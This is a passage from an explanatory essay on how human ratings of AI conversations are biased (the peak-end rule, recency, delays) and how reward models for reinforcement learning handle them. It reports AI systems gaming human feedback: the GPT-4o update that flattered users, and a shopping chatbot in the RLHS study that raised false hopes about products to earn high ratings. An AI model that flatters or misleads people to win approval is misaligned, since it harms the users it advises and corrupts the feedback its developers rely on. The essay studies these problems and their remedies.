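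People rating replies as they arrive may notice delays more. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports that ratings of a health chatbot's replies averaged 4.25 when the replies arrived within ten seconds and 3.98 when they took more than thirty. The correlation between waiting time and rating was −0.18, so waiting time accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Slow replies may also have come from harder questions, so the effect of the wait alone could be smaller.

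### Is a rating the sum of its steps?

Reinforcement learning, the usual method of training a system on scores, works with a reward for each step and aims for the largest total. When people judge a whole conversation or clip, the developer has to infer the reward for each step from that one judgment. The common assumption is that people add up:

*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ,

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the rewards for the steps and *G* is the value of the whole. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the standard version for comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers recording A to recording B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*G*_A − *G*_B)). If the two sums are equal, the probability is one half, and if A's is higher by 2, it is 88%.

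The participants in the cold-water and film experiments did not follow this additive rule. Many versions of the rule also discount, multiplying the reward by another factor below 1 at each later step. With a factor of 0.9, the last of ten turns counts 39% as much as the first, the reverse of a recency effect.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) describes a method that starts by dividing the credit for a judgment evenly among the steps, because nobody can know beforehand which steps earned it. If a user rated the two ten-turn conversations by the peak-end rule, each reply in the uneven one would get a credit of 0.95 and each reply in the steady one 0.7, so dull replies would earn more than good ones. With more conversations, the method could learn to separate brilliant replies from the dull ones around them.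 But no fixed reward for each level of reply can reproduce the peak-end rule, because the rule gives ten replies at 7 and twenty replies at 7 the same score.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) still make this assumption in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. They train systems on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" for whole recordings, and assume that every recording with a better label has a higher discounted sum of rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare complete recordings instead of short segments, to limit the damage if the model of human preferences is wrong. Complete recordings give raters the context they need but take longer to watch, so memory can distort the judgment more.

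Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, cite the peak-end rule as one reason to doubt that people rate an experience by adding up independent judgments of each step. Their models still add up rewards, but each reward can depend on a hidden state, a running summary of what has happened so far. This summary could store the peak. If the reward at each step is the change in the running peak-end average, the uneven conversation earns 4 for its opening reply, 0 for each of the next seven, 6 for the brilliant ninth and −0.5 for the last. These rewards add up to 9.5, the conversation's peak-end average.

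Early and colleagues tested their models on five simulated tasks, such as fetching a key before entering a treasure zone, and found that the models could recover rewards that depended on earlier events. A computer generated the ratings, so the tests don't show how well the models capture human memory. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, treat one score at the end of an episode as a function of the whole episode rather than as a sum. They also tested their method only in simulations, using small grid worlds.

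More realistic models of raters could make the problem worse, because a reward model that accurately reproduces the peak-end rule would train a system to exploit it more efficiently than a crude one would. Early and colleagues point out that a hidden state may represent either a sensible preference about the order of events or a bias in how people add up their impressions. To correct the bias, a developer has to separate it from the preference, then train the system on the value of the steps without the distortion. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, for the same reason that they couldn't settle whose assessment of a holiday should count.

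### Flattery and hindsight

Judgments made in the moment may have a different weakness, a bias towards agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

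In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its tests before the release had not caught the problem. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users' response.

The peak-end rule doesn't explain this, because each click rated a single reply that was still on the screen. The clicks could accurately record that users liked being flattered, but they left out the flattery's later effect, which users could not yet judge.

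Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether feedback informed by later events trains a better system. Their chatbot advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn a product's features only by asking the chatbot, which could see them. Customers who have just received encouraging advice will rate it highly, because the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes.

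In the alternative method, a second language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator sees the outcome before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. A language model also played the evaluator during training. When it gave feedback immediately, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customers' true utility fell below zero. Both rose when it saw the simulated outcome first.

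Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of the two trained chatbots. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the person paid.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
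| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, they were also not reliably related to how well each person had done.

The later ratings were better because the participants had learned whether the product did what they needed. They learned this within minutes, so their memory of the conversation had hardly faded. The study is therefore good evidence for telling raters about outcomes, but no evidence that waiting alone improves ratings. Outcomes are also unusually clear in shopping. If somebody asks a chatbot whether to confront a sister about an old quarrel, the result may take months to appear and have many causes. The measure of true utility also leaves out the time people spent talking to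 the chatbot.

### Better ratings

When final ratings neglect the middle of a conversation, the most direct remedy is to ask for a rating of each reply. The developer can then calculate the mean or total and see which reply caused a low score. Smith and colleagues found that final ratings varied more between batches of data than ratings of individual replies did, which is another reason to rate each reply. But a conversation can be repetitive even when every reply is acceptable on its own. Combining the two kinds of rating revealed differences between chatbots faster than using either kind alone, so there is a case for keeping both.

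Ratings of turns are most useful when they come from the user. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models support people in a crisis, had clinicians label individual turns. Their agreement was about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the paper withdrew its analysis of how quality changed from turn to turn. On the same conversations, the clinicians' agreement on the final reply was 0.64. They had instructions to grade that reply, so the higher agreement may partly reflect a clearer task. Chu and colleagues' outside annotators also agreed poorly at first on a five-point scale, although most of their ratings were within a point of one another.

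Asking users to rate every reply is tiresome for them, so a developer might try to predict their ratings instead. Wang and colleagues built an automatic judge that predicts a user's ratings from their past ones, and tested it on 6,474 replies rated by 90 users. Its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own, which was better than any other method they tried but too weak to replace the users. Rating individual replies also does not address flattery, since a thumbs-up already rates an individual reply.

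An easier remedy is to change the final question. Asking "How good were the replies on average?" might reduce the influence of the best and last turns, as a similar wording did in reports of everyday happiness. Nobody seems to have tested this on conversations with AI systems. Even if it works, an average ignores length, so the rating would not penalize a system for taking ten turns over a task that needs two.

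Time therefore needs a separate measure, which the software can record without relying on anyone's memory. Suppose one system finishes a task in two turns and another in ten, and every reply scores 7. The mean and the peak-end average are 7 for both. If the developer subtracts half a point per turn, the scores become 6 and 2. Siro and colleagues note that evaluations of task systems have traditionally considered the effort a conversation takes as well as its success. The right penalty depends on the purpose, because someone writing to a diary companion may enjoy a long session, while someone changing a flight wants to finish quickly. Developers could ask users whether the conversation took longer than it should have and use the answers to set the penalty.

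Delayed ratings can capture outcomes, as the shop experiment suggests, but they can miss the details of the conversation. By the following week, a user may remember only that the chatbot solved the problem, or that it was rude once. Before rating the conversation again, the user can reread the transcript and see how long the conversation took. Comparing the new rating with the original would show the developer how much of a high score remains once the user knows how the advice turned out.
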